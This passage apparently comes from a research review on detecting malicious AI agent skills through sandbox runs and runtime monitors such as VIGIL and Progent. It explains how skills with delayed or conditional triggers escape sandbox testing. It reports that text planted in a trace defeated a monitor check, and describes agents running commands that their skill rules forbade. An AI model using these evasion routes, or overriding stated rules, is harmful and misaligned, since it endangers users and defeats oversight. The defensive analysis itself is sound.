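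Runtime evidence made the largest difference. Static findings alone made the judge so cautious that it missed most of the malicious skills. Adding them to runtime evidence helped it find five more malicious skills than runtime evidence alone, with no new false alarms. This is a small gain, especially as Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once.

Running the skills may also account for only part of the improvement. The runtime evidence includes Claude Opus 4.8's notes on which instructions it considered unsafe and why. The judge that worked from the text alone was a Qwen model and had no such notes, so the gain may come partly from adding the assessment of a second, possibly better, model. A fairer comparison would have given the judge Opus's assessment of the files, made without running the skills.

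The framework did much better than the scanners on the same 140 skills. The full framework found 68 of the malicious skills with 5 false alarms. Cisco's scanner found 73 with 33 false alarms, or 68 with 40 when its LLM was switched on. However, the scanner's LLM had 8 billion parameters, while the framework's main judge had 122 billion. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

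A judge can also overrule the runtime evidence, as happened in one of the five false alarms. A skill called research-lookup used a key to log in to an online service and told users to install a tool with the vendor's own download command. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The judge's report described the download command as a benign set-up step in one place and listed it as an attack in another, and the final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92.

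### When the test agent refuses

The detection rates of these systems are hard to compare because they treat refusals differently. Lan and Xiao count a skill as detected if the agent refuses its harmful instruction. Ji and colleagues' system requires an observable violation, so a skill that the agent refuses to follow counts as missed. In most of its misses on wild skills, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out.

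Other studies use intermediate rules. Zhao and colleagues treat a refused run as inconclusive. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) leaves a skill labelled suspicious until the log contains a harmful action attributable to the skill.

| Study | Result when the agent refuses |
|---|---|
| Lan and Xiao | Malicious, recorded as "harmful blocked" |
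| *MalSkillBench* | Verified attack, if the attack consists only of instructions |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Score of at least 85 for a dangerous instruction found in the skill's files |
| Zhao and colleagues | Inconclusive |
| *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* | Still suspicious, not malicious |
| Ji and colleagues | Missed, unless the run breaks a rule in some other way |

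The choice can change a result a great deal. In a hypothetical test of 50 malicious skills, the agent carries out the harm in 30, refuses in 15 and never reaches the harmful part in 5. Lan and Xiao's rule would give a recall of 90%, and Ji and colleagues' rule would give 60%. Zhao and colleagues would report 30 confirmed cases and 20 inconclusive ones.

A more cautious test agent would therefore tend to lower SkillDetonate's detection rate, but it might leave Runtime Skill Audit's unchanged. Ji and colleagues tested with a DeepSeek model, which probably raised their detection rate, since DeepSeek-V4 caused harm more often than any other model in Xie and colleagues' tests of skill combinations.

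A marketplace deciding whether to list a skill should count an instruction the agent refused as a detection if a reviewer can find that instruction in the skill's files, because the next user's model may be less cautious. But the refusal alone is weak evidence, because a cautious agent may also refuse to use a legitimate tool for testing network defences. The reviewer has to check what the agent refused to do and whether the skill's purpose explains that instruction.

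Refusals should not count when the sandbox itself is being judged. They show that the agent recognised something harmful in the text, which static inspection can also do. They do not show whether the prepared files and tasks can trigger behaviour that nobody noticed by reading. Studies of runtime detection should therefore report refusals separately from harmful behaviour triggered in the sandbox.

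A similar problem arises when an agent agrees to a harmful step but the run ends before it can act. For this reason, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes declared intent from verified execution. For one combination of agent and skill-writing model, Yang et al. counted 451 of 471 malicious skills as successful under a rule that accepts a declared intention to run the harmful step. But they verified almost no executions, mainly because a two-minute limit tended to stop the agent before the command finished.

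## What a clean sandbox run proves

A clean sandbox run shows that a skill did no recorded harm under one set of conditions. How well this predicts the skill's later behaviour depends on how likely the run was to reveal any harm the skill contained. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a single attempt doesn't cover all of a skill's behaviour, and that the absence of malicious actions isn't enough to call a skill benign. More runs help detect some kinds of harm but not others.

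### The chance of catching a rare trigger

Let p be the probability that one sandbox run triggers a skill's harmful behaviour and records it. The run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one run catches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, five independent runs will catch it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the chance is 1%, five runs will catch it only 5% of the time.

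| Runs | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

For behaviour that occurs with probability p in each run, a 95% chance of catching it requires n runs, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). This gives 29 runs for p = 10% and 299 for p = 1%. One to five runs are enough for behaviour that occurs in most runs, but they will usually miss anything rare.

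### What zero failures can rule out

A tester who has seen only clean runs wants to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the value of p at which n clean runs in a row would happen just 5% of the time. This again means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 clean runs, p is probably no more than about 1%. The approximation is poor below about 30 runs, where solving the equation exactly is better. Five clean runs are compatible with a p of up to 45%, and one clean run with a p of up to 95%.

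Most skills are harmless and have a p of zero, so these limits are not estimates of p. Suppose 5% of skills are malicious and each malicious one has a p of 10%. Five clean runs would lower the probability that a skill is malicious from 5% to 3.0%. If p were 1%, the probability would fall only to 4.8%.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, adds that the rule applies to subgroups, which matters for context-dependent harm. If a skill passes 300 runs but only 10 of them included a folder with credentials, the limit for users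 with such a folder is 26%, based on those 10 runs, rather than the 1% based on all 300.

### When more runs don't help

The value of p depends on the test as well as the skill. It is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × f × r

Here c is the chance that the run contains the trigger, f is the chance that the agent then carries out the harmful step, and r is the chance that the harm happens before the run ends and appears in the record. If the sandbox never contains the trigger, c is zero, so p is zero and no number of runs will detect the harm.

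The report-writing skill described earlier starts deleting old reports on 1 May, so a thousand sandbox runs in March would all be clean. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on p at 0.3%, which is correct for runs in March but doesn't apply to runs in May.

The formula also assumes independent runs, and repeated runs on one machine often aren't independent. Suppose a skill does harm on every machine with a certain program installed, and one user in ten has that program. Three hundred runs on a single test machine have a 10% chance of catching the harm, the same as one run, because the machine either has the program or doesn't. One run on each of 30 randomly chosen user machines would catch it 96% of the time. Repeated runs on one machine do help if the uncertainty comes from the model, which may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

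### Supplying the trigger

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can raise c by reproducing that trigger in the sandbox. For the report-writing skill, this could just mean setting the clock to 1 May.

Reading a skill before testing it helps more when harm needs several conditions at once. For example, a skill might do harm only if the folder is a code repository, the machine has a saved cloud login and the user asks to publish something. If a tester sets up environments at random and each condition holds independently in half of them, all three hold in one run in eight on average. The tester would need 23 runs for a 95% chance of seeing all three together at least once. A tester who has read the skill and noticed the conditions can supply all three in the first run.

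The best evidence that this works comes from *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Its system reads a skill's description to work out what the task requires, then searches the skill's files for behaviour that goes beyond this. For each suspected behaviour, it simulates an ordinary environment and a second one that adds the smallest item the behaviour needs, such as a fake credential. The agent does the same task in both, with and without the skill, so the system can discount anything the agent would have done anyway.

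According to its documentation, one skill deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the relevant folder and gave no confirmation. The files disappeared when the skill was enabled and stayed when it wasn't. A reviewer model that only read the skill had accepted the documentation's claim.

The team measured recall on three collections of harmful skills, and then again with parts of the system removed:

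| Version | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | *MalSkillBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.5% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Without decoys | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Reading only | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| Running only, with no guidance from the files | 2% | 8% | 4% |

Running skills on unguided tasks revealed almost nothing. Without decoys, the system did no better than when it only read the files, which suggests that most of the benefit of running the skills came from the prepared conditions.

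The results for the reduced versions are less precise than they look. On SkillTrustBench and *MalSkillBench*, most of these percentages fit samples of 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills, although Li, Ying and colleagues state that only their timing test used a sample. The drop to one or two detections in 25 is too large to be chance, but the size of the decoys' effect is uncertain. Preparation also isn't always better than reading the files. The strongest file-reading reviewer found 98.7% of the harmful skills in *MalSkillBench*, slightly more than SkillSentry did. On SkillTrustBench, however, it flagged 49.5% of the harmless skills, compared with 4.2% for SkillSentry.

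Unguided runs caught only 4% of the harmful skills, probably because a few skills do harm on almost any task and the rest need something the sandbox lacks. Repeating the unguided runs would then keep finding the same few. If every harmful skill instead had a 4% chance of being caught in each run (p = 4%), 74 runs would give a 95% chance of catching any given one.

SkillSentry sensibly reports a result as "unresolved" if a test never reaches the suspected behaviour, and gives a skill a clean result only if all the required tests finish without a violation. But it can only prepare for conditions it finds in the bundle. Lan and Xiao acknowledge a similar limit for Runtime Skill Audit, since a skill that appears safe under the generated tasks may still respond to untested inputs, outside events or long interactions.

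### One run for most of 6,309 listings

Pandey and colleagues covered a broader range of skills, with little preparation for each. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 3,947 listings sampled from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get attention, and those that nobody seemed to use, so the results describe moderately popular skills on the two marketplaces. One publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

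A Claude model read every file in each bundle, and four fixed checks looked for things like hard-coded passwords and invisible characters. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the agent, then ran the selected skills in a sandbox without open internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from another company, judged the trace for most listings. The team selected skills without considering whether they looked dangerous, so the study can show what sandbox runs find among apparently harmless skills.

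The sandbox runs triggered little of what the files made possible. Half of the listings could reach a shell, but only about one in twelve were recorded using one. Even if all of those were in the half with shell access, about five in six of the listings in that half did not use it during the runs.

The one-in-twelve figure is rough because it counts only calls to the shell tool, and the agent makes some of those for its own purposes. The separate log of running programs shows language runtimes, which execute scripts, for 1,448 listings and package installers for 1,105. Some of that activity may also come from the agent, so neither log shows how many skills ran commands.

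### Why disagreement doesn't show which method is right

The study compared the two methods on threats, meaning signs of malicious intent, and on risks, which include dangerous access without any such intent.

| Flagged by | Threats | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox run only | 33 | 708 |

Reading found 303 threats and the sandbox found 44, but they had only 11 in common. That is still more than the two or so that unrelated methods would share by chance.

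If only reading flagged a listing, the listing may contain harm that the run didn't trigger, or the reader may have misjudged it. If only the sandbox flagged it, the skill may have done something that its text doesn't reveal, the agent may have acted on its own, or the judge may have misread the trace. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, so they don't show that reading is seven times as sensitive as the sandbox or that it raises hundreds of false alarms. Telling the explanations apart takes further evidence, such as a run with the suspected trigger supplied or a control run without the skill.

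The sandbox's threat flags in particular may be unreliable, because they cover only three patterns of behaviour and the team already knew that two of these produce false positives. But human review of the flagged listings was unfinished when the study appeared, so neither method has a measured error rate.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping catches, would probably give the wrong number of threats here, because it assumes that every flag is correct and that both methods search independently for the same thing. The estimate would be 303 × 44 / 11, or about 1,200 threats, of which both methods would have missed nearly 900. At that rate, the 140 benign listings that reviewers read in full should have included about 20 threats. The reviewers found none, though they could only find what was visible in the files.

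Reading and sandbox testing differed in the problems they detected. Reading found unvetted outside components in 703 listings, while the sandbox found them in only one, because a dependency that isn't used during a run leaves no trace. The sandbox found more problems that spread beyond the component where they began, in 730 listings compared with 526 for reading. A clean run is therefore weak evidence about a skill's dependencies, even when it is good evidence about what the agent did during that run.

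Metano Labs, which built the scanner, has not released the scan reports, prompts or skills, so outsiders can't recompute the results. The company's commercial interest is probably a bigger problem for the claim that marketplaces should profile what skills can do, since its scanner does this, than for the comparison between reading skills and running them. That comparison is less flattering to the company because it shows that half of its own system contributed few threat findings.

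### Several runs for 4,287 suspicious skills

Liu and colleagues instead ran only the 4,287 skills that matched at least one of 14 suspicious patterns, three to five times each. A model wrote requests for typical, unusual and hostile use. The sandbox contained fake keys and monitored for four warning signs: a fake key leaving the machine, unexpected network traffic, hidden code unpacking itself, and attempts to gain administrator access.

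The selection left out 94,093 skills, which never ran. Liu and colleagues classified them as likely benign, but any harmful skill that matched none of the patterns would be among them. The best evidence about this group comes from a separate accuracy test. Two researchers drew skills from the group at random, read their code and ran them, ending up with 150 they considered harmless. By the rule of three, finding no harmful skills in 150 would limit the harmful share to 2%, or about 1,900 skills in the whole group. The true limit is higher because the researchers had replaced 12 skills they disagreed about.

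Among the skills that did run, 762 showed a warning sign and 3,525 showed none. Three to five runs would catch a trigger with p = 10% only 27% to 41% of the time. The requests varied between runs, but every run used the same kind of machine and lasted at most a minute. The fake keys made c high for ordinary credential theft, but a skill that waited for a particular business application would not have triggered.

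Some attacks need more than one session, so even a much longer single run could miss them. The researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed skills and classified 1.9% as attacks that store something in one session and use it in a later one. At that rate, there would be about 78 such skills among all the unconfirmed candidates, compared with the 157 skills they confirmed.

More runs would be expensive but feasible. Running all 98,380 skills 299 times, for a minute each, would take one machine about 56 years or a thousand machines about three weeks, and model usage would cost extra. These runs would reliably find triggers with a p of 1% or more in that sandbox. The money would probably be better spent on varying the machines, dates and stored files, since 299 runs in the same container would still miss every trigger the container lacks.

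### Why SkillDetonate missed malicious skills

Ji and colleagues knew which skills were malicious and classified every miss by its cause, so their evidence on missed detections is unusually direct. SkillDetonate missed about 77 of the 622 real malicious skills in their original form. Each of the three causes they identified lowers a different part of p.

- In most misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. This is a low f. It may have refused, or decided that a condition in the text didn't apply.
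- Other skills needed something that the sandbox didn't provide, such as a working server, an access key or a registered account. Without it they did nothing, so c was zero.
- A few runs reached the limit of 900 seconds before the harm occurred, which is a low r.

A longer time limit helps only with slow runs, and imitation services help only when a service is missing. Repeating the run can help if the agent sometimes follows the instruction, but not if it always refuses. An agent told to skip anything unsafe, like the one Truong-Le and colleagues used, has an f near zero by design. The absence of harm from its trace therefore means very little, and the useful evidence is in the notes on what it skipped.

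Ji and colleagues argue that none of these causes is a flaw in the detector, because it correctly judged what the agent did. That is a fair description of the software, but for a marketplace, a skill that does nothing in the sandbox and then steals a key on a customer's machine is still a missed detection.

Software can also behave differently when it detects a test, so a clean run may reflect the test and not ordinary use.

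### Remedies from older kinds of software

Malware analysts faced the same problem before agent skills existed. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) proposed following a program down several paths instead of waiting for the conditions that trigger each one. The system tracks which of the program's decisions depend on outside input, such as the date or the presence of a file. At each of these decisions, it saves a snapshot of the running program and lets the program continue. Later it restores the snapshot, changes the input so that the decision goes the other way, and records what happens.

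Moser and colleagues found that many malware samples behaved differently depending on what they read from their environment. Unlike a random search, their method also identifies the circumstances in which a suspicious action occurs. Its main drawback is the number of possible paths, since a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a million.

Browser extensions needed a different approach because they react to web pages. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) used HoneyPages, which change their structure and content to match what an extension looks for. If an extension acts only on pages with a certain element, the HoneyPage can supply it. Hulk also triggered the many events that extensions listen for. SkillExplorer tested voice-assistant skills, so it had to hold a conversation with them. According to Pandey and colleagues, it generated spoken-style requests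 and compared the data each skill asked for with the skill's stated policy.

Much of this also applies to agent skills. Their scripts are ordinary programs, so multi-path exploration could work on them directly. SkillSentry's decoys resemble HoneyPages because both give the software what it seems to be looking for. Generated requests serve the same purpose as SkillExplorer's conversations.

The instructions in SKILL.md are harder to explore. With an instruction such as "if the project looks abandoned, delete its old branches", the model judges what counts as abandoned, and no code defines the condition. A tester could save the conversation and files just before the decision, make the project look older and resume. But the tester has to guess which change will alter the model's judgement, whereas the malware system can often calculate the input it needs.

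The model may also behave differently on the same input, so trying each branch once isn't enough. If the agent follows a harmful instruction 10% of the time when its condition holds, each condition needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A skill with ten such conditions would need 290 runs, even if the tester knew all ten and could create each one.

Ji and colleagues suggest training a test agent that carries out every branch of the instructions, much as malware analysts force programs to run branches they would otherwise skip. This would bring f close to one and could remove the most common cause of SkillDetonate's misses. However, the test agent would show actions that a skill's text can lead to but that a normal agent might never take. It might also run a dangerous command that a harmless skill mentions only as a warning, so a reviewer would still have to check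 whether the skill calls for the action.

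## Runtime verification of a skill's actions

A sandbox run shows what a skill does under conditions a tester supplied. A runtime monitor works during live use, on the user's own machine and files, so it is running when a trigger occurs. If the report-writing skill described earlier starts deleting old reports on 1 May, the first delete command reaches the monitor that day. Whether the monitor stops the command depends on what it can observe, what its rules forbid and how quickly it applies them.

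### Events, traces, properties and monitors

An event is the record of one action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a general monitoring design for agents in which each event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and some data, such as a tool's name and inputs. A trace is a finite sequence of events in the order they reach the monitor. A property is the set of traces that comply with a rule. For the rule "never delete a file without confirmation", the set contains every trace in which a confirmation precedes each deletion.

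A monitor has a state, which serves as its memory. When an event e arrives, the monitor moves from its state q to a new state q′ = δ(q, e) and returns a verdict λ(q′), such as "permit" or "reject". For the deletion rule, the state could be a list of files the user has agreed to delete. A confirmation adds a file to the list, and a command to delete a file that isn't on the list produces "reject".

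In runtime verification, a monitor checks a system while it runs, on whatever inputs real use supplies. Each verdict applies only to the current run, but the monitor will check the next run too. Testing also runs the system, but beforehand and on inputs the tester chose. A proof covers every possible run, but it needs a program with a precise meaning, which the English instructions in a skill lack.

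### What a monitor of one run can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a single run of a program step by step and halt it just before a violation. Such a monitor has no information about future steps or other possible runs, and Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it.

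One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on it allows everything except sending a message.

The rule "no secret is sent out" is also a safety property, provided the trace records what each message contains. If an agent sends the user's SSH key to a stranger, that one event breaks the rule, and no later action can recall the key.

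"Every change is eventually backed up" is not a safety property. An agent that has edited 40 files and backed up none hasn't yet broken the rule, because its next action could be the backup, and this remains true after any number of further edits. The monitor can reach a verdict only when the run ends, which is too late to prevent anything. Halting the agent early would make things worse by leaving the edited files without a backup.

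A deadline turns this into a rule that a monitor can enforce, such as "no more than ten actions may pass between a change and its backup". The monitor can halt the agent before an eleventh action. A deadline in minutes is harder to enforce because, as Schneider points out, time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Monitors that can add actions as well as block them can enforce some further rules, for instance by making the backup themselves.

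Secrets can also leak without being copied, which is harder to detect. A message that contains no secret may still depend on one. To check, a monitor would need to know what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, but that run never took place. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the agent reads a file, but this blocks many harmless messages. SkillDetonate's marker tracking is a compromise between testing for dependence and enforcing the stricter rule.

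### Rules that compare several runs

A trace from one machine also cannot show whether a skill follows the rule "the skill acts the same on every machine". Suppose a trace from one laptop shows the skill listing a folder, writing a summary and uploading it. The trace would be identical whether the skill does this everywhere or breaks the rule by uploading the summary only from machines with a cloud login.

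Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such rules their name. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces, taken alone, belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it applies to the whole collection T of runs that a system can produce. The rule about machines could be written as

for all runs t and t′ in T: if request(t) = request(t′), then actions(t) = actions(t′)

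This rule adapts one of their security examples, which requires runs that look alike to an ordinary user at the start to keep looking alike. It takes two traces to show that a skill breaks the rule. Rules about averages over all runs also can't be checked from a single trace.

A monitor that covers only one run therefore can't detect context-dependence, because that requires comparing stored runs from different machines. It can still detect a harmful act in that run. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid useful differences in behaviour, since a folder organiser has to act differently in different folders.

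### How VIGIL works

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agent skills. Six of the eight researchers had worked on *No Attack Required*, the study that found agents breaking the safety rules in their own skills. VIGIL runs outside the agent and pauses a tool call before it takes effect. It then works in four steps.

1. *Trace abstraction.* VIGIL converts the tool calls so far into events with a common format: an action, its named inputs, whether it succeeded, and a short extract of the output. Reading a file counts as the same action whether the agent used a shell command or a special tool.
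2. *Policy grounding.* A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written rules into a formal language, using the actions, input names and values that occur in the trace. Ordinary code then checks the draft. VIGIL reports any rule it can't express in this way as unsupported.
3. *Solver check.* VIGIL passes the facts of the trace and the formal rule to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If they can't, the run breaks the rule.
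4. *Intervention.* VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event at fault. The surrounding system can then end the run, ask the user, or restore a saved copy and let the agent try another way.

The formal language has templates for common rules, such as that an action must never occur, must precede another, or must follow another within a set number of events. The language model drafts the rules but doesn't check the run against them, so persuasive text in a skill can't change the verdict once a rule is fixed.

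### The dashcam example

Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a recorded run in which an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent must produce masks, images that mark the moving objects. Because the camera also moves, the agent first estimates the camera's motion as a mathematical transform, M, and uses M to align each frame with the next. Anything that still moves after alignment is probably a vehicle or a pedestrian.

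The rule is that an intermediate result that requires validation must be validated before use:

□(reqVal(x) ∧ consume(x) ⇒ ◇⁻valid(x))

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". In words, whenever a step consumes a result x that requires validation, an earlier step must have validated x.

The trace contains these facts about the third and fifth events:

- e₃ estimates the camera's motion, and its output is M.
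- e₅ aligns the frames, and its input is M.
- No event before e₅ validates M.

VIGIL applies the rule to e₅, with M in place of x. The rule then requires an earlier event e′ whose action is "validate" and whose target is M. The trace has no such event, so the solver reports a contradiction. It also returns the part of the rule that caused the contradiction, the condition on e₅, so VIGIL would block the alignment step.

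A monitor that examined each call separately would pass this run, because every call is acceptable by itself. The agent did run a validation, but it came later and checked only the format of the finished masks. A wrong M could leave a pedestrian marked as background in a mask that passes this check. The variable x matters because it ties the validation to the object that the agent later uses.

VIGIL reaches its verdict by assuming that anything missing from the trace did not happen. This assumption is safe only if the trace is complete.

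### How many violations it caught

The main test used 152 recorded agent runs, of which 72 broke a rule stated in a skill and 80 did not. The researchers compared VIGIL with two earlier enforcement systems and an LLM judge.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. One rule requires the user to confirm before a bank transfer to anyone who is not a verified family member. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of allowed and forbidden tool calls and blocks any call that no rule allows. The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read the whole trace and the rules.

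| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 96% | 10% |
| LLM judge | 48 | 5 | 67% | 6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 56% | 59% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47% | 15% |

VIGIL's advantage in recall is too large to be due to chance. Its measured false-positive rate is exactly 10%, not below 10% as stated in the abstract, and with 80 benign runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. Extracting each command's inputs, such as file paths, is essential to VIGIL's recall, which fell to 64% when the researchers removed that step.

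However, the selection of runs favours VIGIL. The researchers kept a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded runs whose trace lacked the evidence to decide. The 96% therefore measures recall only on violations that are visible in a trace. The set also concentrates on rules about order and earlier results, which AgentSpec and Progent were not designed to check. Progent normally derives its list from the user's task and updates it during the run, but here it received rules derived from the skill, which probably explains some of its 47 false alarms.

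VIGIL's advantage nearly disappears on two public benchmarks where a single call usually reveals the violation. Its F1 score was 94.2% on AgentDojo, compared with 94.1% for the LLM judge, and 96.3% on SafeAgentBench, compared with 96.0% for AgentSpec. Checking the whole trace seems to help mainly with rules that depend on history. For simpler prohibitions, a monitor that needs fewer resources does about as well.

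Each trace took 4.38 seconds on average, of which abstraction took 0.06 seconds, the language model's translation 4.05 and the solver 0.27. Li, Chen and colleagues call this "effectively free", but they measured it once per trace, while a live monitor has to decide before each relevant call. In a run with 30 such calls, repeating every step would add about two minutes, and reusing the translated rules would add about ten seconds. However, the translation relies on words from the trace, so a rule translated early in a run may lack the names of later actions. AgentSpec's hand-written rules add only milliseconds.

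### Violations in deployed skills

The team also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills already in use, from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic and from open catalogues. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. They did not label the runs without alerts, so the study doesn't show how many violations VIGIL missed.

One confirmed case involves skills from Databricks, a data platform. The core skill instructs the agent to stop immediately if the company's command-line program is missing or older than version 0.292.0. Other skills in the same collection instruct the agent to deploy projects with that program but don't mention the version. The agent ran the version check, got a result that did not match the requirement, and ran Databricks commands anyway. The formal rule is a simple precedence that requires a successful version check before every Databricks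 command.

Another case comes from the security company Trail of Bits, whose collection includes skills for fuzzing. One skill adds a memory-error detector to the program under test. The detector maps, but doesn't reserve, more than 16 terabytes of memory addresses, so the user has to switch off the fuzzer's memory limit, or the tests may silently miss crashes. The agent added the detector but left the limit on for both fuzzers it used. No skill stated this requirement for the whole combination, so the researchers took the rule from the detector's documentation.

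These verdicts came from replayed traces, in which VIGIL identified the call it would have blocked rather than blocking it live. The researchers had replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only recorded each command, which may have affected the results. In the Databricks case, for example, the unexpected version could have come from a stand-in, although the agent should still have stopped when it read that version.

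Neither case involves an attacker. NVIDIA acknowledged a similar gap in its own skills, where an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors because it had no retry limit.

### Detecting harm without knowing the trigger

For delayed activation, the main advantage of a monitor is that people have to identify the forbidden act but don't have to predict its trigger. A rule against deleting reports without confirmation works the same way on 1 May as on 1 March, whether a date, a counter, an edited web page or a new model triggers the deletion.

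This advantage holds only if the act is visible in the trace, a rule forbids it, and the verdict comes before the act takes effect.

A monitor cannot see what a script does if it records only the call that started the script. VIGIL missed a violation by a script called secure_archive.py for this reason. The rule required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. The script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the trace contained only the command to run the script.

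Ferrando gives a general test for this problem. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict. The monitor can always be right only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for any two traces that can occur. A script that performed the integrity check would have produced the same single event as one that skipped it, so a monitor of tool calls has to block both or pass both. Recording system calls, as SkillDetonate does, would reveal the deletion. The problem may affect a minority of malicious skills, since Liu and colleagues found most of the flaws in such skills in the instructions, which the agent carries out through tool calls. But an instruction can also tell the agent to run a script.

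A monitor detects only actions that break a rule, so it misses many ordinary faults. In *SkillShift-Bench*, the agent returned an outdated figure after a website changed its layout, but it did nothing that a typical rule would forbid. Rules can also permit too much. If they let a file-tidying skill delete anything in the downloads folder, the monitor will let it delete a tax return there.

A rule can also forbid too much. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, the written rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk" when translating it, so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent rescheduled a single meeting.

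### Deciding before the effect

A monitor that reads the log afterwards can report a deletion but can't prevent it. According to Ferrando, prevention requires the monitor to check each effect before it happens. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the effect the agent is about to cause, and L the set of permitted sequences. The monitor allows x only if ux, the sequence u followed by x, belongs to L.

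At the start, u is empty and therefore permitted. Blocking an action leaves u unchanged, and releasing one produces another permitted sequence. By induction, every completed sequence belongs to L. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor, that the system handles actions one at a time, and that a blocked action doesn't happen. It fails if two agents act at once without coordination, or if the system lets a call through when the monitor is slow to respond.

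The best evidence on how early a monitor can detect an attack comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They used MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to check recorded runs from AgentDojo against five general rules. Each rule requires approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out. Of 1,931 successful attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4%, at that call in 17.7%, and not at all in 29.9%. Early alarms typically came one tool call ahead, so a system that waits for several warning signs before acting would often be too late.

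The experiment replayed finished runs, so it doesn't measure how an agent responds to a blocked call. In live use, the agent might try a different call.

### Who writes the rules

VIGIL can take its rules from the skill's own documentation, which makes sense if the author is honest. The Databricks skill's author wanted the version check, and the monitor enforces it. A malicious author, however, can leave out any rule that would stop the attack, or write one that permits it. The file organiser's written instructions include sending .json files for review, so a monitor that enforced only the author's rules would let the agent send auth.json.

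Li, Chen and colleagues avoid this in their threat model by assuming that the operator (the person or company running the agent) wrote the rules. But their study of deployed skills used rules from the skills' documentation as well as outside sources, so it is good evidence about honest skills with defects but much weaker evidence about malicious ones.

An operator could write a few general rules for all skills, like the five that Kekatos and colleagues tested. These need no cooperation from the skill's author, but they are imprecise. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of benign runs. In the banking tasks, where benign runs often include payments, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. VIGIL, whose rules are more specific, flagged 99.3% of violations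 and about 11% of benign cases on the same benchmark. The studies selected and labelled their cases differently, but the more specific rules probably explain part of the difference in results.

More specific rules can use the history of a run, for example by allowing payment only to a recipient that the agent found in the user's own records. Kekatos and colleagues showed that text planted in the trace could defeat a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They prevented this bypass, without adding false alarms, by accepting a recipient only from the lookup that returned it.

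Rules can also come from the user's request. In Progent, a language model reads the task and drafts a list of the tool calls the task needs. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice, the first list allows only a search for that email. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and a solver determines whether each change narrows or expands the list. Progent applies narrowing changes automatically, but a person or a preset policy must approve expansions. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

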